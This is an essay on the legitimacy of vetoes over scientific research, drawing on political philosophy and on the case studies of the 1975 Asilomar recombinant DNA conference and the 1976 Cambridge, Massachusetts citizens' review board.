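# Who may stop research: scientists, states or the public

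## What a veto over research is and how to judge one

A veto over research is a decision by someone other than the researcher to block a line of research, temporarily or permanently. Scientists, city councils, governments, international committees and companies have all claimed such a veto, usually because the research could harm people who had no part in choosing it. In 2021 a Harvard research group planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden as a first step towards experiments on cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. The Saami Council, an organisation of the indigenous Sámi people, objected, and the flight did not take place. The case raises the question of whether the objectors had a right to stop the flight or only the power to do so, and who had that right if they did not.

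Many vetoes are moratoriums, which halt research for a stated time or until stated conditions are met. A halt with neither an end date nor conditions is a ban, even if it is called a moratorium. Refusing to fund research is, at least in principle, weaker than a veto, because a researcher who is denied a grant may look for money elsewhere, while a veto forbids the work no matter who pays for it. The difference is smaller when a single funder pays for nearly a whole field.

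### The right to stop research and the power to stop it

Authority over research can be legitimate, effective, both or neither. It is legitimate if the people bound by its decisions have reason to accept its right to make them. It is effective if people obey those decisions, including people who disagree with them.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish the right to rule from the widespread belief that a body has that right. They argue that a body has the right only if the people to whom it addresses its rules have "content-independent" moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere when others comply. In their example, a club member who agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow each of them, including the ones she thinks silly. By this standard, a veto over research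 is legitimate only if a biologist who thinks it mistaken still has a reason to respect it, beyond fear of punishment or concern for her own career.

The Soviet Union had the power to stop research in genetics, but not the right. The state stopped it for twenty-five years, according to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Republic of Science* (1962). This veto was about as effective as any on record. But Soviet geneticists obeyed out of fear of the state, and Buchanan and Keohane rule out fear as a basis for legitimacy.

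The reverse case is a body with standing and no effect, and Polanyi describes one from his own career. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on public money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list scientific subjects that deserved more support. A year later the Society's Council sent the universities a letter with seven recommendations for new schools of research, including one for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever told him about the recommendation. The parallel with a veto is loose, since the Society was recommending research and not forbidding it. Still, a committee that rules against an experiment but has no power over the laboratory is in much the same position.

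Right and power affect each other. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that belief in legitimacy gets people to comply with rules that go against their interests, even when they could easily evade the penalty. A government without it must either put up with disobedience or become a police state. This matters a good deal for research, because much of it happens in laboratories that inspectors rarely visit. Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests that a rule overrides. A veto on a promising treatment therefore needs far more defence than a veto on an experiment that hardly anyone wants to do. Power also affects right. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has a weaker claim to rule to the extent that it cannot do the job it exists for, so a body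 that everyone ignores will probably not keep its right for long.

### The claim of scientists

In the 1930s and 1940s, a strong movement in Britain wanted to direct science towards public welfare. Polanyi wrote against it, calling the aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical". His reasons are still the best starting point for arguing that only researchers should decide about research.

Polanyi asks the reader to imagine a group of helpers with a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, the method fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving everyone a full set of duplicates helps only a little. The helpers succeed if they assemble the puzzle in sight of one another, so that the others can see from each new piece what to try next. A manager who directed every move would reduce the group to the abilities of one person. Polanyi argues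 that science advances in the same way as the helpers who can see one another's work, with scientists responding to published results, and that central direction would bring it nearly to a standstill.

No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but Polanyi argues that each can judge contributions in the fields next to her own. These neighbouring fields overlap, forming chains that carry a common standard of merit from astronomy to medicine. Scientists exercise this authority over each other through appointments, journal refereeing and grants, with no superior above them. In his view, outsiders have no place in the chain and so are not competent to judge.

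Polanyi's last argument is that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because even well-informed people cannot see what a discovery will lead to. He concludes: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example is a BBC discussion programme in January 1945, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked, only months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

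This is a strong argument against steering research but a much weaker one against stopping it. In the sentence just quoted, Polanyi concedes that outsiders can stop research, but argues that they cannot get the science they would prefer by doing so. The bomb is also an awkward example for his purpose. He and Russell failed to foresee a weapon, so the ignorance that makes planners bad at predicting benefits also makes scientists bad at predicting harms. Polanyi lists the standards by which scientists judge each other's work as plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject) and originality. They do not include danger to third parties. He also expressly sets aside industrial and government laboratories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about outside influence seriously but thinks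 his main conclusions need to be more moderate, which seems right.

Researchers are usually the first to see what an experiment could do, and their control of journals, posts and grants lets them discourage it. Scientific self-governance, meaning limits that researchers set and police among themselves, is based on this knowledge and control. Molecular biologists set such limits at Asilomar in 1975.

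### The claim of the public

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a very different standard, "well-ordered science", in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Under this standard, the public controls the research agenda and the applications of research, guided by democratic deliberation. His view differs from Polanyi's partly over merit. Polanyi believes that scientists share one standard of merit across the whole of science. According to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), a review in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher rejects any single standard of scientific significance, because what makes a question worth asking depends on the context in which people ask it. If so, expertise alone cannot settle which research matters, and non-scientists can have a role in deciding.

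Kitcher does not propose to put research to a popular vote. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the steps of the deliberation he has in mind:

1. People with different initial preferences revise them in the light of new information, out of respect for the preferences of others, and aim at a consensus about which problems matter and how much.
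2. A panel of impartial experts estimates the chances that research will deliver the outcomes they want.
3. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas from what the experts and the deliberators have supplied.
4. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the wishes of the community.

Science is well ordered if actual policy matches what the procedure would have produced, even if the procedure never takes place. In a later book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher extended the ideal beyond the choice of research agenda, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

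The proposal is attractive because it relies on experts to estimate what research can achieve without letting them decide what is worth achieving. It could easily accommodate a veto, since informed deliberators might well leave some line of research off every agenda.

The trouble with Kitcher's standard is that it depends on what ideal deliberators would decide. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, finds that Kitcher's own arguments do not support measuring science against an imagined deliberation. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that the ideal cannot guide action. Kitcher replies that such critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, but Larroulet Philippi thinks the problem remains even if one grants the distinction. The problem is especially sharp for a veto, because somebody has to announce the decision, and a ministry, a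 protest group and a company can each claim that ideal deliberators would have taken its side. A real body, such as a jury of citizens chosen by lot, can at least report what it decided. Kitcher's standard also requires deciding who belongs to the "community", since an experiment in one country may endanger people in another. One proposed answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

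### The claim of states

The argument for states, which is perhaps harder to rebut, is that they can make a veto binding. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that self-governing associations, such as professional bodies and trade unions, either depend on their members' voluntary compliance or work "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws and enforcement when a member refuses. Only territorial units have achieved a monopoly of legitimate coercion. A scientific academy is such an association, so it can expel or shame a member who does a forbidden experiment but cannot itself force the laboratory to close.

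Democratic states also answer to voters, but they don't have to decide every technical matter in parliament. Scharpf points out in his later paper that independent agencies in democracies make policy under laws that define their purposes and means, and that a legislature can reverse their choices or revoke their independence. So a state can leave decisions about dangerous experiments to specialists while the public keeps some control over the specialists. The public has no such control over a self-appointed committee of scientists or an imaginary assembly.

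The weakness of a state's claim to a veto is that its authority ends at its border. Scharpf gives the example of an interest-rate decision by the German central bank, which could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised it. A laboratory accident or an experiment on the atmosphere can also affect people across a border. Scharpf also describes how firms and capital move to wherever the rules suit them, and how governments adjust their rules for fear of losing them. Researchers and their investors can likewise take their work to a country that permits what their home country forbids, a practice called jurisdiction shopping. An experiment may therefore go ahead even when a state's veto is legitimate and well enforced.

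### Three sources of legitimacy and an international standard

Each claimant relies on a different reason for obedience. Scharpf, a political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, drawing on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from participation, and people should obey because the decision expresses their own preferences. With output legitimacy, they should obey because the decision solves a common problem that they could not solve separately. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2013) adds throughput, which concerns the process between input and output. She judges it by how well the process works, whether the people in charge answer for it, whether outsiders can see it, and how open it is to those who want a hearing.

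Suppose a health ministry forbids an experiment on a virus. Input depends on whether patients, virologists and the laboratory's neighbours had a say, through elections or more directly. Throughput depends on whether officials published their reasons, heard objections and kept people with money at stake out of the decision. Output depends on whether the public ended up better off.

According to Schmidt, many scholars of the European Union treat good results and participation as partial substitutes for each other. Scharpf allows trade-offs but denies that either could fully replace the other. Schmidt thinks process works differently, because a fair procedure will not persuade people to accept a bad policy, yet a corrupt or biased one discredits even a good policy. Her claim is mainly about what the public will believe, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense, but bias also seems a fair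 reason to doubt a body's actual right.

Vetoes fit poorly into this scheme because their results are so hard to observe. A successful veto prevents both an accident and a discovery, and neither the ministry nor its critics can show what would have happened without it. Output arguments for stopping research therefore rest largely on estimates. This makes process unusually important, because the losing side needs to be able to trust whoever makes those estimates.

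Above the level of the state the difficulty is greater, since there are no world elections. Buchanan and Keohane wrote for that setting, with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council in mind. They reject the idea that the consent of all states is what makes an international body legitimate, because it would hand a veto to tyrannies that have no legitimacy to pass on. They reject global democracy as a requirement too, because no global public exists that could exercise it. In their place they propose a standard with several parts:

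- Democratic states that respect rights must go on consenting to the institution. This is a strong presumption, and one such state's refusal need not be fatal.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better, and must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. The more fully it meets these tests, the stronger its claim.
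- Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge all this, and to challenge the institution's goals and the question of whom it answers to.

The demand for openness is important because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution performs well, but they can tell whether it withholds the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds evidence to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car. It is also not enough for an institution to answer to somebody. They note that the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, which does not ensure that the people under its rules get a hearing.

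Buchanan and Keohane offer this standard "for the time being" and deliberately require less than justice, arguing that people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can jointly support. The standard fits a standing organisation better than a single conference, which has no record to judge its integrity by. They do not require everyone affected by an institution to help evaluate it, a concession that matters particularly for research. An international committee could meet the standard while the people most exposed to an experiment had no seat, and many of those people would find that hard to accept.

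### Five questions for any case

The first question to ask about a veto over research is who made the decision. This is often less obvious than it looks, since a body that recommends a halt may leave the decision to a funder or a university. The second is what gave them the right to decide, which could be expertise, election, law, ownership of the laboratory, or the fact that the risk would fall on them. The third is who was affected but absent from the decision. This includes people who would have borne the risk and people who might have gained from the research, such as patients. Those who might have gained tend to be harder to identify.

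Two questions to ask about a veto are whom it bound and whether it held. Scientists who agree on a limit bind at most each other, while a state binds everyone on its territory. A veto can hold for bad reasons, as the Soviet one did, so holding doesn't show that it was right. Six months of obedience is also weak evidence that a veto held if nobody could do the experiment yet or nobody wanted to. Better evidence comes from cases where someone disagreed, had the means to go ahead, and did not.

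## Asilomar 1975, where scientists set their own limits

From July 1974 to February 1975, molecular biologists held off on certain DNA experiments because eleven American colleagues had asked them to. Many scientists objected, and some had already been planning the experiments. The halt ended with a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. That meeting has become the standard example of scientific self-governance.

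The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at precise points with enzymes, some of which leave ends that join easily to other pieces. A researcher could then attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copied the foreign gene as it multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which laboratories had grown for decades and which also lives in the human gut.

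### The worry about gut bacteria

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz, who was interested in copying SV40 DNA inside bacteria, described the plans at a workshop at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed.

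Pollack feared that *E. coli* carrying tumour genes might infect laboratory workers. SV40 had already reached people through some lots of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

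Laboratory habits made the danger more plausible. Many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson describes viruses on open benches, and researchers sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth with only a cotton plug to protect them. Berg organised a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 to discuss such hazards. Francis Black of Yale objected there that precautions would use up grants and time, and that people who believed in controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

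By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the gene worked there. After Boyer described the method at a conference on nucleic acids, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg. Meanwhile other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

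The committee published its answer in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature
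- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They reasoned that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a new piece of DNA might spread far from the laboratory. For experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, they asked only that scientists take care. They also wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee and scientists from around the world to meet early the next year.

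The signatories conceded that they had hardly any data on the hazards and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg resists calling the letter a moratorium because it singled out certain types of experiment. The word still fits, since the signatories named the experiments and the condition for resuming them. But the condition was vague (some attempt to evaluate the hazards, and some resolution of the open questions), and they did not say who would decide whether it had been met. In practice, that was decided at a conference that three of them helped to organise.

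### Four days in February

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, of whom 83 were from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The best outside account is *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) by Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at the conference. He writes that most of the conference was like any other scientific meeting, with slides, data and technical questions.

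The participants' main conclusion was that most of the research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* rests on two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and his fellow organisers set out four levels of containment.

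| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the organism much more harmful or an infection untreatable | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
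| Moderate | Some probability of an organism that could cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; hosts and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; hosts and plasmids shown by tests to stay confined |

A researcher joining DNA from two bacteria that swap genes in nature could work at the minimal level of containment. DNA from warm-blooded animals called for the moderate level and a weakened host, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The participants also wanted some experiments postponed, however secure the laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

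The scheme called for a weakened host bacterium so that safety would depend less on lab workers following procedures. If the bacterium could not survive in a human gut, an escape would matter much less. Participants designed such bacteria in unscheduled workshops during their free time. The risk levels were largely guesswork. The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and proposed to start with strict standards and change them as evidence came in.

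On the last morning the participants received a statement of about 2,500 words at 8.30, began discussing it at nine and had to finish by noon. They voted on each section by show of hands. Dworkin says people proposed amendments too fast for anyone to write them down, and that requests for fuller discussion met with reminders of the time. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group. The statement nevertheless passed by an overwhelming majority. Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson voted against it, according to Grace (2015) in *The Asilomar Conference*. Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter asking for the halt.

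### The NIH guidelines and whom they bound

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met right after Asilomar and spent about a year turning the statement into guidelines, which the NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (air locks, protective clothing and showers), and a biological one. At the lowest biological level, EK1, researchers used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. EK3 also required researchers to test the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

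The NIH made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its grants, which bound most of the field in the United States. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. He treated one in Israel and the other in Italy, but the NIH could still penalise him because it funded his research. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, describes the outcome in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. An NIH inquiry found that Cline had broken the guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects, and Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

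The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research and so had no grant to lose. Around 1980, firms including Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans to the committee when they wanted to move from the laboratory to the factory. The committee then had to decide whether to discuss trade secrets in closed meetings. Fredrickson persuaded its members to review the firms' plans until the Food and Drug Administration could develop its own oversight. This was a sensible stopgap, but it depended on the firms' willingness to take advice.

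The guidelines had no legal force abroad either, although several countries wrote similar rules. A British working party reported in January 1975, before Asilomar. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the advisory committee that the European Molecular Biology Organization ran from 1975 to 1980.

### Why the scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both report that everyone observed the halt. It was voluntary and had no inspectors, so this can only mean that nobody is known to have broken it. Still, some scientists complied against their own wishes, so the halt did test whether they would accept voluntary limits.

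Grace lists the small size of the field, the cooperation of funders, and the risks of legal liability and legislation among the factors that seemed to matter, though they did not all matter at the same time. In July 1974 only "several groups" were planning such work, according to the letter, and its signatories included Boyer and Cohen, the two men most closely associated with the method. A biologist who ignored the signatories would have needed materials from a small circle of laboratories and, before long, favourable reviews from the same people. There were also few major funders. Polanyi described this kind of mutual authority, but here scientists used it to stop work that might be dangerous.

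On the third evening, Dworkin told the participants that they might have to pay if their work injured someone. He writes that lawyers would have found this obvious, but the scientists found it novel and frightening. If the idea was new to them, fear of liability cannot explain why they had held off for the previous seven months. It probably helps explain how strict the rules were, since several drafters told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced the statement.

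Scientists feared legislation from the start, and Dworkin says speakers at Asilomar kept repeating that it was crucial to avoid outside control. The threat grew after the meeting, when members of Congress, states and towns drafted bills, and opponents asked courts to forbid the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of citizens took up the question. Congress never passed a law, and the NIH guidelines remained the main control. The scientists governed themselves partly because they expected someone else to do it if they failed, which fits Scharpf's description of associations that work "in the shadow of the state".

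The halt also required little sacrifice. It lasted seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments, and everyone knew that participants would reconsider it at a meeting. Its success is weak evidence that scientists would obey colleagues who asked them to give up a promising line of work for ten years.

### The people and questions left out

According to their own report, the organisers invited people whom the session chairmen had chosen, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. They did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies. They taped the discussions but asked the Academy to forbid anyone to copy or distribute the tapes. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

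Four lawyers attended, including the husband of Maxine Singer, a biologist on the organising committee. Dworkin says there were about 35 scientists for every policy expert. He says the chairmen ignored policy questions from the floor, or ruled them out of order, until the Wednesday evening, when three of the lawyers had twenty minutes each. Nobody asked whether the research should happen at all. He thought it was too late to ask by then, because the technique existed and everyone was excited about it.

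Dworkin was no enemy of the organisers, which makes his criticism more damaging. He objected that scientists who decide what controls apply to scientists have a conflict of interest. However well they behave, they will look like foxes guarding a chicken coop, and he thought that a body facing such controversial questions could not survive a charge it could not answer. He also pointed out that the conference had no power to bind anyone.

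The organisers invited their opponents, but the most vocal ones boycotted the conference. They belonged to Science for the People, a radical movement of scientists, and sent Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues' *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* instead. According to Dworkin, they accused the "molecular biology community" of usurping the decision and called for the general public to take a direct part. Dworkin thinks the boycott was their only practical choice, because attending and losing the vote would have lent moral weight to a statement they rejected. The group later sent its criticisms to the NIH committee too, complaining that officials had "brushed aside" many objections. The historian Botelho ranks its biologists among the earliest to think seriously about who would gain power from genetic engineering and who would lose out.

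Grace notes that the organisers had also kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press was already discussing the engineering of human beings in the early 1970s. The organisers' decision to leave these topics out was understandable, since they had four days and a fairly well-defined safety problem to solve, but they made it without asking anyone else.

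Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, scholars who want wider public deliberation about gene editing, criticize Asilomar in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that scientists there first narrowed the question to the risk they knew best, the escape of organisms from a laboratory. The public then had to defer to scientists, who knew the most about that risk, and anyone who raised a different concern seemed not to understand the science. On this view, the lasting effect of Asilomar was to let scientists decide which questions about their work were public questions. In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that such self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended in "reactive distrust".

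Jasanoff and colleagues' main evidence is the long fight over genetically modified crops. The scientists in 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, patents, or the effects on farmers and food supplies. People around the world later fought over these issues through boycotts, lawsuits and the destruction of test plots. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret that fight as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. This seems partly right. A broader group in 1975 might have foreseen some of the conflict, but it is hard to believe that any meeting could have settled a dispute about farming and trade twenty years in advance.

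These critics also slightly overstate how narrow the agenda was when they write that the organisers excluded ethics and that industrial-scale use was never discussed. The programme included one evening session on ethical and legal concerns, and one sentence in the summary statement warns that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. Both topics still received little attention, so the central criticism holds.

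### What defenders say

The scientists acted early, about a year after the first recombinant DNA experiments and before anyone had been harmed. Walters argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, so caution was reasonable even though recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique hazard. He contrasts this caution with the reassurances the public heard about donated blood in the early years of AIDS and about beef during the spread of mad cow disease. Dworkin, despite his complaints, could hardly imagine any policy forum meeting earlier in a technology's development. He also credited the organisers with halting their own work and risking their colleagues' anger.

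They also loosened the rules when the evidence allowed it, though slowly at first. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the NIH was taking too long to relax the guidelines. Walters attributes the delay to the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for timely revision. Fredrickson remarks in his memoir that strict limits on experiments also made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. But the NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

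The defenders have a fair point about secrecy. Dworkin counted sixteen journalists at the conference, from publications including the New York Times and Rolling Stone, so Kennedy's "in private" is not quite accurate. But reporters could only tell the public what the scientists had decided. The NIH committee was much more open. It met in public in its early years and published its records, and in late 1978 Fredrickson broadened its membership after prodding from the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. Walters thinks that people then came to see it as representative of the range of public opinion, but Jasanoff and colleagues doubt that the first handful of public members had any effect on policy.

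The safety record is good enough to refute the charge of recklessness. It is a much weaker reply to Jasanoff and Hurlbut, whose complaint would hold even if no bacterium had ever escaped.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute held "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" at Asilomar and tried to improve on the participation of 1975. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a broader group than in 1975 and a wider agenda, which included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of organisms beyond conventional containment. An attendee writing for ISAAA AfriCenter reported that artists, humanities scholars, journalists, officials, companies and civil society groups took part, as did people from Africa, which had no participants in 1975.

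Kong, one of about 300 participants, calls the gathering "our own collective bubble" in *On Trust* (2025). The Genetic Engineering and Society Center at North Carolina State University drew the lesson that governance needed better public engagement as well as more oversight.

Critics objected before the meeting was over. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement, signed by 49 organisations and 41 individuals, that rejected the conference as a "closed-door event of screened participants" which favoured those who stood to gain. The signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through a regulator with political authority and independent finances. GMWatch, a campaign group that signed the statement, also says that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied to attend and were not admitted. It neither names them nor gives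 the organisers' reasons, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, the organisers admitted a much wider range of people than in 1975 but still controlled who could attend.

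## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976, where citizens decided on a laboratory

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a board of residents whether they should resume. Scientists had worked out an answer at Asilomar the year before, and the NIH guidelines were just making it a condition of federal grants. Neither process had given people who lived near a laboratory a say in the decision.

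### Harvard's plan and its opponents

Harvard wanted to convert space in its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility, one step below the strictest level of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how little the city knew about the plan. The university announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of the Cambridge Chronicle on 19 February 1976. The notice described renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people attended the meeting.

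Harvard's biologists disagreed about the plan. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the facility, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch an infection. Some of the objectors were close to Science for the People, the radical group that had boycotted Asilomar. The Harvard Crimson's *Keeping Science Accountable* names Jonathan Beckwith, Richard Lewontin and Jonathan King among the members who opposed the research. The group warned that the facility's exhaust system would blow towards a daycare centre.

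The dispute reached the council in two ways. Worried scientists invited a councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the plan. Then on 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary of Mayor Alfred Vellucci noticed. Vellucci knew no molecular biology, but he had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He was a showman, but he also had reason to take the hazard seriously. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where residents had long complained that other people decided where to put hazardous workplaces, and he suspected that years of factory work in the city had killed his father.

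### Two hearings and a halt

The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. According to Harvard Magazine, hundreds of people came to the first, which lasted until about two in the morning. Cambridge Day reports that pickets outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Inside, it says, scientists answered questions about zero risk in terms of probability, and their answers were poorly received. Councillor Saundra Graham said that scientists must be deeply divided if politicians had to settle the matter. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor.

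Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complains that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. If so, the hearings were less open than they looked, although the opponents clearly got heard.

At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Accounts differ on what it covered. Scheffler and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People reported that the halt covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, and objected that supposedly safer work was continuing at both universities. The group's version is probably right, since it was complaining about this gap within weeks of the vote. The council later extended the halt by another three months, or by four according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

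The council had a legal basis for going further, because Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prevent nuisances and causes of sickness. The words "good faith" suggest that it preferred to rely on the universities' cooperation, which it got. Anyone who agrees to a voluntary halt risks appearing to admit guilt. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day that the scientists' pause was "noble" but that residents took it as an admission of guilt.

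### Choosing the board and hearing the evidence

The council left the choice of a review board to the city manager, James Sullivan. In the letter setting up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. If he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral members, he expected the supporters and opponents to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because scientists were themselves divided and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also saw a problem in letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. So he approached residents from different walks of life and neighbourhoods.

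The board's nine members included a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University. Park and Thacher (1977) report in *Dealing With Experts* that the chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. None of the members did research in biology. But several had medical or technical training, and Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so the usual description of the board as ordinary citizens is a little generous. Sullivan picked the members himself, whereas the organisers of a modern citizens' jury would usually draw lots.

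Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Over about four months, its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. They then deliberated for 25 hours. They thought of themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

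They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead, on stricter terms than the NIH required. The main ones were these:

- Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures, and train all laboratory staff in safeguards against accidents.
- Each institution's own biohazards committee needed a technician and a community member with no ties to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve.
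- Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened host of at least the EK2 grade.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their host strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in their workers, for instance by examining gut bacteria, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.

The board also wanted a city committee to oversee the institutions' committees. It urged the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and to keep a registry of laboratory workers to help detect diseases that were slow to appear. It did not address the wider ethics of genetic engineering, which it considered beyond its task. It did say that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

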